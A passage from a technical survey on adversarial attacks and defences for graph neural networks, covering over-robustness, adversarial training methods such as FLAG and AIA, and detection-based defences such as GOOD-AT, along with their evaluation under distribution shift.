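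where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary error rate, and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}$ and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{over}}$ are the probabilities that some permitted edit produces an adversarial or an over-robust example. The weights cannot be negative. If $g$ is a Bayes classifier, the set of allowed models also contains one, and exact ties between classes have probability zero, then every model that minimises the objective is a Bayes classifier.

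This follows because a Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error rate and agrees with $g$ on every edited graph, so both robustness terms are zero. Any model that disagreed with it on a set of graphs with positive probability would have a higher error rate and could not make up the difference in the robustness terms. The agreement on edited graphs holds in a CSBM with $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, because any arrangement of edges can occur. If some edits produce graphs that never occur naturally, the data do not determine the best label for those graphs.

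The objective has to include the ordinary error rate, because a classifier that always picks the less likely class has no adversarial or over-robust examples. Both definitions require a correct prediction on the original graph.

The theorem does not apply to adversarial risk with a fixed label, the measure that most attack studies use. At $K=1$, three added edges change the Bayes classifier's prediction on 46.8% of nodes, so its accuracy under attack by that measure is at most 53.2%. An MLP does not use the graph, so it keeps its clean accuracy of 64.6%. The fixed-label measure therefore ranks the MLP above the most accurate classifier possible, and a trade-off appears because the measure penalises changes in prediction even when they are correct.

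The theorem also does not show that training will find such a model, or that an ordinary GNN can represent it. It covers only a single added node under an unchanged distribution. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the Bayes classifier, so a model that was optimal for the old network has no guarantee in the new one.

### How far the results apply to real graphs

In CSBMs, as in citation graphs, most nodes have few neighbours, so a few added edges can outweigh the original ones. But CSBMs lack the very well-connected nodes of many real networks, so Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many neighbours. They found similar over-robustness.

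Other simplifications are harder to remove. Unlike a real citation graph, a CSBM has two classes and independent edges. The Bayes classifier also uses the true values of $p$ and $q$ and the label of every training node, whereas citation benchmarks often supply only 20 labels per class.

On real graphs, nobody can compute a node's correct label after an edit, so Gosch and colleagues measured only how many edges could be added before the prediction changed. On Cora-ML, they linked each test node to nodes with similar features from one other class. For nodes with a single neighbour, the GCN's prediction stayed the same after a median of more than ten added edges. With only 20 labelled nodes per class, predictions for such nodes stayed the same after an average of over 40 added edges in all four citation graphs tested, when the edges led to the class that required the most edges to change the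 prediction. Adding label propagation reduced the number of edges needed and barely affected accuracy, which on Cora-ML with full labels was 87.1% for the GCN alone and 86.7% with label propagation.

Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. This is plausible because, in CSBMs where edges matter, the number of edits needed to change the Bayes classifier's answer is on average no greater than the node's number of neighbours. But a paper's words may identify its field so clearly that forty odd citations should not change the label, just as edges hardly matter in CSBMs at $K=5$. Lower resistance after label propagation could mean either less over-robustness or more fragility.

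Later work has used the reference classifier to judge attacks. *AHSG* (2024) introduces an attack meant to preserve each node's main meaning, and tests this by counting the nodes that a Bayes classifier labels correctly both before and after the edits. The classifier uses both features and structure. This test can reveal an attack that succeeds largely by changing the correct labels, but because the classifier's accuracy on clean graphs is 92.4%, it can be wrong about individual nodes.

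## Adversarial training used to improve accuracy on shifted data

Researchers developed adversarial training as a defence against attacks, but on graphs they have also used it to raise accuracy on unattacked test data, such as later papers or new families of molecules. The gains are mostly small. They are evidence that robustness transfers only if the same training both makes a model harder to attack and reduces its loss of accuracy under natural shift, and very few studies have measured both effects.

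### The min-max objective

Adversarial training tries to minimise the adversarial risk defined earlier. For changes to node features, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is over perturbations $\delta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ and aims to increase the loss as much as possible, while the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. The standard method runs PGD for several steps on the current model and then updates the weights once, using only the last perturbation. With eight PGD steps, training takes roughly eight times as long as standard training.

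*Graph Adversarial Training* (2019) applied this idea to node features as a defence, with perturbations that took account of the graph's structure. In *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead used adversarial perturbations as extra training data to raise accuracy on unperturbed test data. They called their method FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs). The approach was slightly surprising because adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed images.

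### How FLAG works

FLAG changes node features and leaves the edges alone. Each update of the model has five steps.

1. Draw a perturbation $\delta_1$ at random, with every entry between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.
2. Run the GNN on the perturbed features and calculate the loss. A single backward pass gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the perturbation.
3. Add the weight gradient to a running total, without changing the weights yet. Then move every entry of the perturbation by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss:
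$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y)\big).$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has seen $M$ perturbations. Kong and colleagues always used $M=3$.
5. Update the weights once with the average of the $M$ gradients, where $\tau$ is the learning rate:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big).$$

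FLAG has no projection step, so a perturbation is limited only by the number of steps $M$ and the step size $\alpha$, which keep each entry within $M\alpha$ of its original value. Molecules have categorical features, such as atom type, so FLAG perturbs the embeddings of those features instead. In node classification, it can use a larger $\alpha$ for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones.

With $M=3$, a third of every FLAG update comes from random noise, a third from noise after one attack step and a third from noise after two. FLAG therefore minimises an average loss over perturbations of different strengths. This does not quite solve the min-max problem, because adversarial risk depends on the worst perturbation. Kong and colleagues wanted the strengths to vary because they thought it would help the model generalise.

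### FLAG's gains on OGB

Kong and colleagues tested FLAG on the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), which includes OGB-Arxiv. Most of OGB's standard splits already contain a shift. The table gives the change in test score when they added FLAG to existing models, all from 2020 or earlier.

| Dataset | How the test data differ | Models | Average change, points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arxiv | Later papers | 4 | +0.3 | +0.1 to +0.7 |
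| Mag | Later papers | 1 | +0.6 | – |
| Molhiv | New molecular scaffolds | 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 to +1.0 |
| Molpcba | New molecular scaffolds | 5 | +1.0 | +0.6 to +1.3 |
| Products | Products that sell less well | 3 | +1.3 | +0.7 to +2.3 |
| Proteins | Other species | 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 to +0.2 |
| DDI | Drugs that act on other proteins | 2 | +11.9 | +9.4 to +14.3 |

The large gains on DDI, a network of drug interactions, are uncertain because scores there varied by four to seven points between runs of the same model. Proteins has no node features, so the two models that lost accuracy on it used averages over each node's edges instead.

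The best comparison for tests without distribution shift comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, they trained a GCN with FLAG on six smaller graphs whose training and test nodes come from the same network, with no split by time or position. FLAG changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +1.9 points, with an average gain of 0.15. A GCN on OGB-Arxiv gained 0.3 points. The benefit may be somewhat larger under shift, but this comparison is weak evidence because the datasets differ in many other ways.

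Several of Kong and colleagues' results suggest that FLAG works largely as a general remedy for overfitting. It raised the accuracy of an MLP, which ignores edges, by 0.5 points on Arxiv and 1.4 on Products. On Products, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised a graph attention network's accuracy from 75.7% to 79.5%, and adding FLAG raised it to 81.8%. Dropout gave the larger gain, which would not normally be taken as evidence of robustness to attack.

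Training with a stronger attack also helped less. Kong and colleagues compared FLAG's three perturbations with ordinary PGD training, for which they used eight steps:

| Training | Products, accuracy % | DDI, Hits@20 % | Molhiv, ROC-AUC % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.5 | 53.9 | 75.6 |
| PGD | 81.0 | 62.0 | 76.1 |
| FLAG | 81.8 | 63.3 | 76.5 |

If the gain came from resistance to the worst perturbation, PGD training should have done at least as well as FLAG. The differences on DDI and Molhiv are small compared with the variation between runs, so this is only weak evidence that the gain comes from something else.

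Kong and colleagues suspect that the effect of adversarial training on accuracy depends on the type of feature. Many graph features are discrete, such as a 1 or 0 for whether a paper contains a word. On Cora, adversarial augmentation improved a GCN's accuracy with the original discrete features but reduced it after they added enough Gaussian noise to make the features continuous. This could explain why adversarial training affects clean accuracy differently on graphs and images, but it isn't specific evidence about natural shift.

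They did not report accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, which would show whether FLAG reduced the drop caused by the shift, or accuracy under attack, which would show whether it made the model harder to attack. FLAG improved accuracy on later papers and new scaffolds, but without those two measurements, the results don't show whether robustness transferred.

### Augmentation and domain generalisation

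Several of FLAG's designers later built GDS, an early benchmark for distribution shift on graphs. *A Closer Look at Distribution Shifts and Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Ding, Kong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark, which has eight datasets with different kinds of shift. Most of the domain-generalisation algorithms they tried, which aim to make a model work in environments it has not seen, failed on graphs. Powerful GNNs combined with augmentation usually had the highest accuracy on the shifted data.

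The first finding has held up well, since most of the specialised methods in GOOD also made little difference. The second is harder to interpret. A powerful GNN usually has higher accuracy before the shift too, so it can rank first afterwards even if it loses as many points as a weaker one. Augmentation also includes methods with no adversarial component, such as deleting edges at random.

A later comparison was less favourable to augmentation. In *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift*, Sui, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whole-graph classifiers on seven covariate splits, some scored by accuracy and others by ROC-AUC. Ordinary training averaged 60.7% across the seven. The domain-generalisation method VREx averaged 61.3%, FLAG 60.2% and DropEdge, which deletes random edges, 55.4%. Whether augmentation or domain generalisation does better evidently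 depends on the datasets and on how well researchers tune each method.

### Adversarial Invariant Augmentation

Sui and colleagues argue that an augmentation for covariate shift should create graphs unlike those in the training set while preserving whatever determines the label. FLAG produces graphs that differ little from the training graphs. DropEdge produces graphs that differ more, but it may delete part of the motif or functional group on which the label depends.

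Their own method, Adversarial Invariant Augmentation (AIA), starts from a min-max objective over whole distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{\tilde P:\, D(\tilde P,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{(g,y)\sim\tilde P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(g),y)\big].$$

The distance $D$ is the average size of the change needed to turn graphs from $P$ into graphs from $\tilde P$, with the graphs paired to make that average as small as possible. Because $D$ is an average, much like the distance $\mu$ in the partial bound discussed earlier, the adversary can change some graphs more than others. AIA measures the size of a change by how far it moves the GNN's representation of the graph, and in practice replaces the limit $\rho$ with a penalty.

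Two extra networks, an augmenter and a stable-feature generator, assign weights between 0 and 1 to every node and edge. Training alternates between them and the classifier.

1. The augmenter chooses weights $M_{\text{adv}}$ that raise the classifier's loss, minus the penalty for moving the graph's representation too far.
2. The stable-feature generator chooses weights $M_{\text{sta}}$, which are high for the part it takes to determine the label.
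3. AIA combines the two sets of weights entry by entry:
$$\tilde M = (1-M_{\text{sta}})\,M_{\text{adv}} + M_{\text{sta}}.$$
4. The classifier and the generator learn to predict the label from the combined graph, and also from the stable part alone.

Suppose the augmenter gives each of two edges a weight of 0.2. If the generator gives the first edge a stable weight of 0.9, its combined weight is $0.1\times0.2+0.9=0.92$, so it keeps nearly all of its weight. If the generator gives the second edge a stable weight of 0.1, its combined weight is $0.9\times0.2+0.1=0.28$, so it loses most of its weight.

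The weights can weaken nodes and edges but cannot add new ones. This approach suits the Motif dataset when the base graph changes, because removing edges from a ladder or wheel can leave something like the paths in the test set. It seems less suited to new molecules, whose scaffolds may contain rings that no training molecule has.

The next table compares the three kinds of training. The molecular scores are ROC-AUC. BBBP is a dataset about whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain.

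| Dataset and shifted property | Ordinary training, % | FLAG, % | AIA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base graph | 68.7 | 61.1 | 73.6 |
| Motif, size | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| Coloured digits, colour | 28.6 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| BBBP, scaffold | 68.1 | 67.7 | 70.8 |
| BBBP, size | 78.3 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| HIV, scaffold | 69.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| HIV, size | 59.9 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

AIA beat ordinary training on all seven tests, by an average of 2.2 points on the four molecular ones. FLAG's average gain on those four was close to zero. FLAG lost 1.1 points on the HIV scaffold split, whereas Kong and colleagues found an average gain of 0.5 on Molhiv, which is built from the same HIV data. The two studies used different models and tuning, and both changes are smaller than the variation between runs.

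Sui and colleagues also estimated how far each augmentation moved the training data. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and counts only regions where one distribution has data and the other has none. On four of the splits, the original training and test sets differed by 0.42 to 0.56. FLAG's perturbed graphs differed from the training graphs by at most 0.003, compared with 0.37 to 0.65 for AIA's. Most of these shifts change a graph's structure, but FLAG does not change edges. A model can therefore be perfectly stable under FLAG's perturbations without having trained on anything resembling the test graphs. The adversarial bound likewise failed to cover most natural shifts because they were too far from the training data.

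The adversarial search contributed to AIA's gains, since a version with random weights in place of the augmenter's beat ordinary training but did worse than the full method. However, the main results include only scores after the shift, so AIA may have raised accuracy in general rather than specifically under shift.

The gains also do not show that an AIA model would resist attack. The training leaves unchanged the part of the graph that seems to determine the label, but an attacker would have good reason to edit that part. In a molecule, such an edit may also change the correct label. The generator can also misidentify the part that determines the label. If a scaffold happens to predict the label throughout the training data, AIA may leave the scaffold unchanged.

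### Adversarial training on edges

In adversarial training on edges, the adversary edits the adjacency matrix and the model trains on the edited graph. Gosch and colleagues prove that in a transductive test, the trick described earlier of storing the clean training graph solves the min-max problem. A model's adversarial error cannot be lower than its clean error, because the adversary can leave the graph unchanged. If the model with the lowest clean error ignores all changes to the graph, its adversarial error equals its clean error, so no model can have a lower adversarial error.

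Ordinary training can find a similar solution without an explicit memory. Gosch and colleagues adversarially trained GPR-GNN on Cora, with a budget of as many edge changes as the graph had edges. They also gave it provisional labels that an earlier model had predicted for the unlabelled nodes from the clean graph. GPR-GNN's accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and between 80.6% and 81.7% after four different attacks with the same budget. It had learned to match each node's features to its provisional label and had nearly stopped using edges.

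In the inductive tests, the model has no provisional labels for the test nodes and no stored copy of their neighbourhoods. Training begins with ten epochs on the clean graph. Each later epoch runs a 20-step attack on the current model, then updates the weights on the edited graph.

They used two attacks, PR-BCD and their own LR-BCD. PR-BCD limits only the total number of edge changes, so it can rewire a node completely, which may well change the node's correct label. LR-BCD also limits the changes at each node to half its number of neighbours, rounded down. It ranks the possible edits by strength and accepts each one that fits within the total budget and the budgets of both endpoints. A node with one neighbour has a local budget of zero, so LR-BCD cannot change its edges.

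The results on Citeseer separate the effects of the architecture, the provisional labels and the adversarial training. The attacks could change 25% of the edges.

| Model | No attack, % | LR-BCD, % | PR-BCD, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GPR-GNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPR-GNN with provisional labels | 73.7 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| The same, trained against LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
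| The same, trained against PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Clean accuracy barely changes from row to row, so the gains reflect greater resistance to attack. Adversarial training accounts for 6.4 of the 24.8 points that separate the best model from the GCN under LR-BCD. The provisional labels contribute twice as much, and here they reveal no information about the test nodes. Each model did best against the attack it had trained on, and robustness transferred only partly, even between two edge attacks on the same graph.

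GPR-GNN's weights help explain the differences. The model learns a separate weight for each distance from a node, so it can rely less on neighbours if they become unreliable. Training against PR-BCD almost eliminated the weights for odd distances and kept mainly those for zero, two and four steps. Gosch and colleagues interpret this as the model relying more on the node's own features, since a message that travels two steps can return to where it started. The model trained against LR-BCD used more of the graph.

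EvenNet ignores nodes at odd distances so that it can cope when linked nodes change from mostly similar to mostly different. A model trained against PR-BCD might therefore handle that natural shift fairly well, though Gosch and colleagues did not test this.

The certificates come from running each model on 100,000 random versions of the graph and taking the majority prediction. On Citeseer, certified accuracy against three added edges was 1.7% for the GCN and 69.1% for GPR-GNN trained against LR-BCD. Each random version drops existing edges with a probability of 60% and adds missing ones with a probability of 1%, which in a graph of 2,000 nodes gives every node about 20 false neighbours. A model can score well under this much noise largely by relying on node features, so the certificate is not evidence that it uses edges safely.

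### Perturbing hidden layers

Yang and colleagues tried to combine these forms of training. Their method, PerturbEmbedding, perturbs the vectors inside the GNN by applying $H^{(l)} \leftarrow H^{(l)} + \Delta_H$ at layer $l$. The perturbation $\Delta_H$ can be random noise or the output of a second network trained to raise the loss.

They describe perturbations of features, edges and weights as special cases, because each changes $H$. For example, an edge perturbation $\Delta_A$ in the first layer gives $(A+\Delta_A)XW = AXW + \Delta_A XW$, and the last term is a change to $H$. The algebra is correct, but training against small changes to $H$ covers an edge edit only if the edit's effect on $H$ is small. One false link to a very different node may move a vector well beyond the limit used in training.

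The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on ordinary test nodes. The third column gives the accuracy with an earlier method that trains against PGD attacks on edges.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, % | Edge adversarial training, % | PerturbEmbedding, random, % | PerturbEmbedding, adversarial, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.3 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| Citeseer | 76.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| Pubmed | 87.4 | 87.7 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
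| Chameleon | 64.6 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| Squirrel | 50.7 | 39.0 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| Film | 29.1 | 30.7 | 30.3 | 29.4 |
| Penn94 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 83.0 | 82.7 |

Edge adversarial training raised accuracy slightly on the three citation graphs but lowered it by five to twelve points on three of the four heterophilous ones. PerturbEmbedding avoided these losses. But when Yang and colleagues compare it with other adversarial methods, they report whichever of its two versions scored higher on each dataset, which biases the comparison in its favor.

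Random noise did as well as adversarial noise overall. Across three architectures and seven datasets, the random version of PerturbEmbedding did better in 11 comparisons and the adversarial version in 10, but the adversarial version was more than five points better for the GCN on Squirrel. Together with FLAG's results, this suggests that much of the gain in clean accuracy comes from training on noisy data, whether or not the noise is adversarial.

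Yang and colleagues also added random edges to Citeseer and Chameleon, up to 30%, and ran two structure attacks with a 5% budget. Models trained with random perturbations were more accurate than the plain ones at every level of random edges. They were often more accurate on the clean graphs too, so how much of this advantage is due to robustness can only be judged by comparing each model's drop from its clean accuracy. Random edges are not a natural shift, and Yang and colleagues do not mention adapting the attacks to the defended models. Their main experiments did not test the models on a later period or another network.

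### Later papers and adaptive attacks on OGB-Arxiv

Of these studies, only the one by Gosch and colleagues reports results for the same adversarially trained models under both a strong adaptive attack and a natural shift. OGB-Arxiv's standard test set consists of later papers, so the models' accuracy without an attack reflects a real change over time, although the study does not present this as a test of transfer. Gosch and colleagues trained GPR-GNN and APPNP against LR-BCD with a 5% budget. APPNP combines neighbours at different distances with fixed weights.

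| Model | Later papers, no attack, % | LR-BCD, 5% budget, % | LR-BCD, 10% budget, % | PR-BCD, 10% budget, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 70.6 | 52.4 | 48.4 | 46.9 |
| APPNP, adversarially trained | 68.2 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| GPR-GNN | 71.9 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| GPR-GNN, adversarially trained | 70.9 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 48.4 |

APPNP became clearly more resistant to attack, gaining 5.6 points under the larger LR-BCD budget, but it lost 2.4 points on later papers without an attack. GPR-GNN gained little under LR-BCD, did worse under PR-BCD, and lost a point on later papers. Training against PR-BCD also lowered both models' accuracy without an attack.

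This is evidence that edge adversarial training does not usefully improve accuracy on later papers. It does not fully settle whether robustness transferred, because Gosch and colleagues report no accuracy for held-out papers from the training years. If adversarial training lowered APPNP's accuracy by three points on those papers and by 2.4 on later ones, it would have slightly reduced the model's drop over time. The small drop on GOOD's covariate split by year suggests that there was also little for the training to improve.

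FLAG had the opposite effect on the same standard split, raising accuracy on later papers by 0.1 to 0.7 points, but Kong and colleagues never attacked the resulting models. Any transfer would be easier to detect across the wider time gap that Wu and colleagues used to test EERM, because ordinary training did much worse there. A proper test would score each model on held-out papers from the training years, on later papers, and under an attack designed for that model.

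## Defences that treat an attack as a distribution shift

Another group of defences borrows methods from research on distribution shift. An attack makes some edges or neighbourhoods look unlike the rest, which can also be described as a distribution shift, so these methods might work as defences. They have scored well against attacks, but their designers did not test them under natural shift.

### Where poisoning edits fall

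In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined where poisoning attacks place their edits, using Cora with 10% of the nodes for training. MetaAttack, a widely used poisoning attack that computes gradients through the training process, changed 253 edges at a 5% budget. All but two of the changed edges touched at least one training node, although about 81% of the original edges join two nodes outside the training set.

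To describe the damage, they define a node's community feature $\tilde x$ as the average of its own features and its neighbours' features. The shift is the gap between training and test nodes, averaged over the classes $C$:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x\mid y=c)\,\|\,p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x\mid y=c)\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

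A small training set is easier to distort. Suppose every node has four neighbours, 80% of them in its own class, and the attacker adds 5% more edges, all between training nodes of different classes. If 10% of the nodes are training nodes, each gains two neighbours from other classes, and the share of its community feature that comes from its own class, which also counts the node itself, falls from 84% to 60%. Spreading the same number of edges among the test nodes, which make up 80% of the graph, would lower that share only to 80%. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for graphs with two classes, equal degrees and normally distributed features.

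MetaAttack adjusts to the size of the training set, while PGD with its usual loss keeps changing edges near the training nodes. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora when each attack can change up to 10% of the edges.

| Share of nodes used for training | No attack, % | MetaAttack, % | PGD, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| 50% | 87.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 90% | 93.7 | 79.4 | 93.5 |

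When 90% of the nodes were in the training set, MetaAttack concentrated on the few test nodes and again did a lot of damage, while PGD did almost none.

PGD edits lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 77.9% when it trained on the edited graph (poisoning), but only to 83.4% when it trained on the clean graph and was tested on the edited one (evasion). Most of the harm therefore came from what the model learned. Attackers also need to know which nodes are labelled. When Li and colleagues gave MetaAttack and PGD the wrong split, the attacks did little more damage than random edits.

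Train-test shift explains why some attacks are stronger than others, but not all of the harm they do. If an attacker corrupts training and test neighbourhoods equally, the two distributions still match, but the classes overlap more and accuracy falls. DICE, a simple attack that adds edges between classes and deletes edges within them, spreads its edits over the whole graph, and at a 20% budget it reduced the GCN's accuracy to 77.1%.

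### Training on the test nodes' neighbourhoods

If an attack mostly edits the graph around the training nodes, the neighbourhoods of the test nodes are nearly clean. Li and colleagues use this in a defence called Self-Training Robust GCN (STRG).

1. Train an MLP on the features of the labelled nodes, ignoring the corrupted edges.
2. Use it to predict labels for other nodes, and keep the 80 most confident predictions in each class.
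3. Train a GCN on those nodes, with the MLP's predictions as their labels.

The GCN then learns from nodes whose neighbourhoods resemble those of the nodes it has to classify. The next table compares this defence with a plain GCN and with STABLE under MetaAttack. STABLE is a 2022 defence that refines the graph using representations learned without labels.

| Dataset and budget | GCN, % | STABLE, % | STRG, % |
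|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, no attack | 83.6 | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| Cora, 10% | 71.6 | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| Cora, 20% | 60.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Citeseer, no attack | 74.6 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| Citeseer, 10% | 67.5 | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| Citeseer, 20% | 56.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |

STRG depends on informative node features. Polblogs, a network of political blogs that Li and colleagues use in their attack experiments, has none, so the MLP would have nothing useful to learn from.

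Training on test neighbourhoods could also help under natural shift, such as when papers in a new period have fewer citations. But STRG relies on an MLP trained on the old nodes, which works here because the attacker changed only edges. If the vocabulary of papers also changes, or a concept shift changes what the labels mean, the MLP may assign wrong labels with high confidence, and the GCN will be trained on them.

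An attacker who knows about STRG can spread the edits over the whole graph. Li and colleagues expected such an attack to fail because it would be much weaker, but they did not test it against STRG.

### How GOOD-AT detects edges

Graph OOD-Detection-based Adversarial Training (GOOD-AT), where OOD stands for out-of-distribution, is a defence against evasion attacks. In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary adversarial training on edges teaches a model to keep labels even when changes to the edges have made them wrong. GOOD-AT instead uses attacked graphs to train detectors that recognise false edges.

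1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and fix its weights.
2. Attack the clean graph with PGD. Because PGD samples its final edges at random, each run gives a different graph.
3. Describe each edge by the GCN's outputs for its two end nodes on the attacked graph, together with the nodes' original features.
4. Label the edges that the attack added as out-of-distribution and the original edges as in-distribution, and train a small MLP to tell them apart.
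5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to obtain between 5 and 20 detectors.
6. At test time, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, then classify the nodes with the GCN from step 1.

The design has no fixed rule, such as a similarity threshold, that an attacker could look up and satisfy. However, it can only remove edges, so it cannot restore genuine ones that an attacker has deleted. False alarms also add up, because any single detector can delete an edge. Twenty detectors that each wrongly flagged an independent 1% of genuine edges would together delete about 18% of them.

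False alarms did no visible harm on clean Cora, where accuracy was 85.31% with 20 detectors and 84.51% with five. When PGD changed 15% of the edges, accuracy was 76.81% with 20 detectors and 73.39% with five. On Citeseer, accuracy with 20 detectors was 75.54% without an attack and 67.82% with 15% of the edges changed. Li and colleagues report 81.61% on Cora for ordinary PGD at 15% in another experiment in the same paper, and they do not explain the difference.

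They also ran GOOD-AT on the adaptive graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had published. A model that kept the plain GCN's clean accuracy at every budget would have an area score (RAUC) of 61% on Cora and 22% on Citeseer. On Cora, GOOD-AT scored between 54% and 58% for every attack, while the plain GCN scored as low as 32%. On Citeseer, GOOD-AT scored between 10% and 18%. However, none of these graphs came from an attack on GOOD-AT.

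The main tests are also transductive, so the detectors may partly be recognising edges they have already seen. Li and colleagues therefore added an inductive test. With 10% of edges changed, GOOD-AT scored 76.0% on Cora, compared with 70.3% for Jaccard-GCN and 59.3% for the plain GCN. On Citeseer, it scored 69.2%, compared with 62.3% for the soft-median defence and 49.8% for the GCN. The detectors can evidently recognise attack edges around unfamiliar nodes, at least within one network.

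Training on PGD edges also protected against two related attacks, PR-BCD and its greedy version GR-BCD, and accuracy on Cora stayed above 82% at a 15% budget. Li and colleagues tested only Cora and Citeseer, each with fewer than 2,500 nodes, and did not consider attacks on features. Since GOOD-AT needs a clean graph for training, it does not defend against poisoning.

### Attacks designed for GOOD-AT

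Li and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks that have full access to the detectors. The resampling attack runs PGD as usual, but when it samples the final edges, it discards any that a detector flags and draws others until it has used its budget. The regularised attack adds the detectors' average output to the PGD loss as a penalty, which steers the search towards edges that look genuine. The table shows the results on Cora.

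| Model and attack | 3% of edges, accuracy % | 9%, accuracy % | 15%, accuracy % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary PGD | 78.26 | 72.15 | 66.39 |
| GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | 84.25 | 82.71 | 81.61 |
| GOOD-AT, regularised PGD | 82.94 | 80.54 | 78.63 |
| GOOD-AT, resampling PGD | 82.59 | 79.38 | 76.54 |

An attacker who knew the detectors lowered GOOD-AT's accuracy by about five points at the largest budget, but GOOD-AT was still ten points more accurate than the undefended GCN was under ordinary PGD. This is a harder test than most designers of graph defences have run on their own methods.

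Stronger attacks probably exist. The resampling attack uses the detectors only at the end, so part of its search is wasted on edges that it then has to discard. The regularised attack penalises the detectors' average output, although one detector is enough to delete an edge. Neither attack is designed to trigger false alarms. An attacker could perhaps make GOOD-AT itself delete genuine edges, because the description of an edge includes the GCN's outputs for its end nodes, and new links nearby change those outputs.

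### The proposed trade-off between strength and detectability

Li and colleagues hypothesise from these results that, in general, the more damage an attack does, the further its edges lie from the distribution of genuine edges and the easier they are for an ideal detector to find. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would then have to accept a weaker attack.

The resampling attack is their main evidence for evasion. Its edges pass all the detectors, so GOOD-AT in effect becomes a plain GCN, which still scores 76.54%. Ordinary PGD, which does not have to avoid the detectors, lowers the GCN's score to 66.39%. Avoiding the detectors therefore made the attack about ten points less damaging.

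In the poisoning experiments, attacks that concentrated their edits around the training nodes did more damage than versions that spread them out. At a 20% budget on Cora, spreading MetaAttack's edits evenly raised the GCN's accuracy from 60.3% to 66.8%, while concentrating DICE's edits around the training nodes lowered it from 77.1% to 73.8%. An attacker would spread edits to get round self-training, so hiding from the defence again made the attack weaker. Even so, the spread version of MetaAttack left the GCN about 17 points below its clean accuracy. These runs used a plain GCN, so they do not show how much a spread attack would hurt a model with the self-training defence.

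Some loss of strength is unavoidable for any detector, good or bad. If $U$ is the set of edited graphs that escape detection and $B$ is the set of all graphs within the budget, then

$$\max_{\tilde G\in U}\ell\big(f(\tilde G),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\tilde G\in B}\ell\big(f(\tilde G),y\big),$$

because $U$ is part of $B$. What matters is the size of the gap, and that depends on the detector. Jaccard-GCN also restricts which edges an attacker can use, yet Mujkanovic and colleagues found damaging edges that it kept. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) reports a similar result for attacks that add new nodes. It constrains the attack to preserve the graph's homophily, which makes the new nodes hard for homophily-based defences to identify, and finds that the attack is still effective. An attack can thus look normal by one measure and still do serious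 harm.

Supporters of the hypothesis could reply that homophily is a single property, whereas an ideal detector would use everything that separates false edges from genuine ones. Li and colleagues describe an ideal detector as one at a balance point where neither attacker nor defender can do better by changing strategy. The reply is hard to test, because a strong attack that a real detector misses would show only that the detector was not ideal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the hypothesis and call it more of a conjecture. The experiments do support a narrower claim, that these two attacks become less effective on Cora when they are made to evade these particular detectors.

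### How IDEA applies invariant learning to attacks

Unlike GOOD-AT, which is designed to remove the shift, invariant learning aims for a representation that the shift does not change. In *IDEA*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2023) treat different kinds of attack as different environments and train a GNN to use only what stays predictive in all of them.

In their causal model, each node has a hidden causal feature $C$. In credit scoring, $C$ might be a customer's financial situation, which determines the credit score $Y$ and shapes the customer's attributes and friendships, which form the visible graph $G$. An attack domain $D$, such as the type or strength of an attack, determines a perturbation that also changes $G$. Both $C$ and the perturbation can affect the graph around a neighbouring node.

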